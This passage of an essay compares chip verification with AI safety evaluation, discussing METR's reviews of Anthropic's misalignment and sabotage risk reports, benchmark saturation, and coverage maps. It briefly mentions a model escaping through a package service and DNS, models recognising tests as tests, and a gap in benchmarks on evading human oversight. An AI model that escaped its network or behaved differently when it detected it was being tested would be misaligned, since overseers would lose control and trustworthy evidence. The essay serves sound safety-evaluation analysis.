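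Firm commitments are hard to keep in a field that moves this fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that it drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Setting the criteria early, as Intel did for the Pentium 4, is only a partial answer, because Intel knew what kind of chip it was building, while an AI developer may not know what its next model will be able to do.

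### Right answer, weak argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic are outside checks on whether the evidence supports the decision. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

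They had a much lower opinion of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Doubt about whether a review would detect a higher risk badly weakens any stopping rule. Suppose a review method reports "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. If someone initially thinks the two are equally likely, a "low risk" report should raise their probability that the risk is low only from 50% to 54%. The FIFO's counting scoreboard had the same fault.

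Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that this risk was very low but said that it would probably have disagreed on the basis of Anthropic's report alone. One of the report's main sources was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In its March review of sabotage risk, METR (2026) likewise drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without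 a major incident.

Such evidence is sound, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release a model. Chip teams get the same kind of information from first silicon, and sign-off is meant to keep them from depending on it.

Before release, a developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but this argument gets weaker with each new model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

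### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer measure progress. Saturation superficially resembles coverage closure, since nothing on the list remains to be done. But when a test of dangerous capabilities is saturated, the developer can no longer use it as evidence that a model lacks those capabilities.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a two-week research project alone, and has 40 test tasks that each take a skilled person a day. If the model solves only four, it almost certainly can't manage the project. If it solves all 40, it can probably solve at least 93% of similar tasks, but the developer can't tell whether it could also manage the project, so the tests no longer support the safety argument.

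In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. The model still misread subtle instructions at times, but METR couldn't establish an upper limit and said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic.

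According to the security blogger's summary, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have also saturated, and in its August report the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

Adding harder tasks can make a suite informative again for a while, just as a chip team can add bins once it has filled the old ones. But the chip team is covering more of a design that it has stopped changing, whereas the next AI model is more capable than the last, so a suite that was adequate for one release may be useless for the next.

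### A map, a percentage, or both

The best argument for an explicit map is that gaps are hard to see in an unstructured suite. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading human oversight among nearly 195,000 benchmark questions. Anyone who had drawn up a map first would have seen that this category was empty. The developers of each benchmark could reasonably say that the subject wasn't their job, and without a common list, no one was responsible for it.

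A map also makes it easier to learn from an incident. After the July escape through the package service, an engineer with a list of every service on the training network, including DNS, could have asked which others might carry a message out. OpenAI may well have made such a list and misjudged the DNS settings, but a reviewer can find that mistake too if the list is written down. An incomplete map still leaves unknown gaps, but without a map, reviewers can also miss gaps they could have found by looking.

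The case against turning the map into a percentage is just as strong. Suppose one company lists 200 situations and tests 190 of them, while another lists 1,000 and tests 600. The first reports 95% and the second 60%, even though the second has tested over three times as many situations and knows about 400 gaps instead of ten. A customer or regulator who saw only the percentages would trust the first. A chip's specification puts some limit on how short a credible list can be. Without such a limit, a company can lower its score by listing more of the things that could go wrong.

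The percentage would also be most misleading where the stakes are highest. A bucket would count as covered even if the model had recognised every test in it as a test, and a total would give the weakness an attacker would most want to exploit the same weight as a harmless one. Chip managers have decades of experience with what 98% coverage did and didn't prevent, but a minister or a company board would probably read "98% of AI risks tested" as meaning that 2% of the danger was left.

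These arguments are compatible, because the first is for listing the situations to test and the second is only against combining the results into a total. A developer could publish the list with the number of tests, the failures and the upper bound for each situation, and leave out the total. An untested situation involving a serious harm would then be a reason to delay a release, but complete coverage would only allow the safety review to begin. METR's reviewers could take each of Anthropic's eight claims and ask which situations on the list support it, how many trials each one had, and whether the model detected that they were tests.
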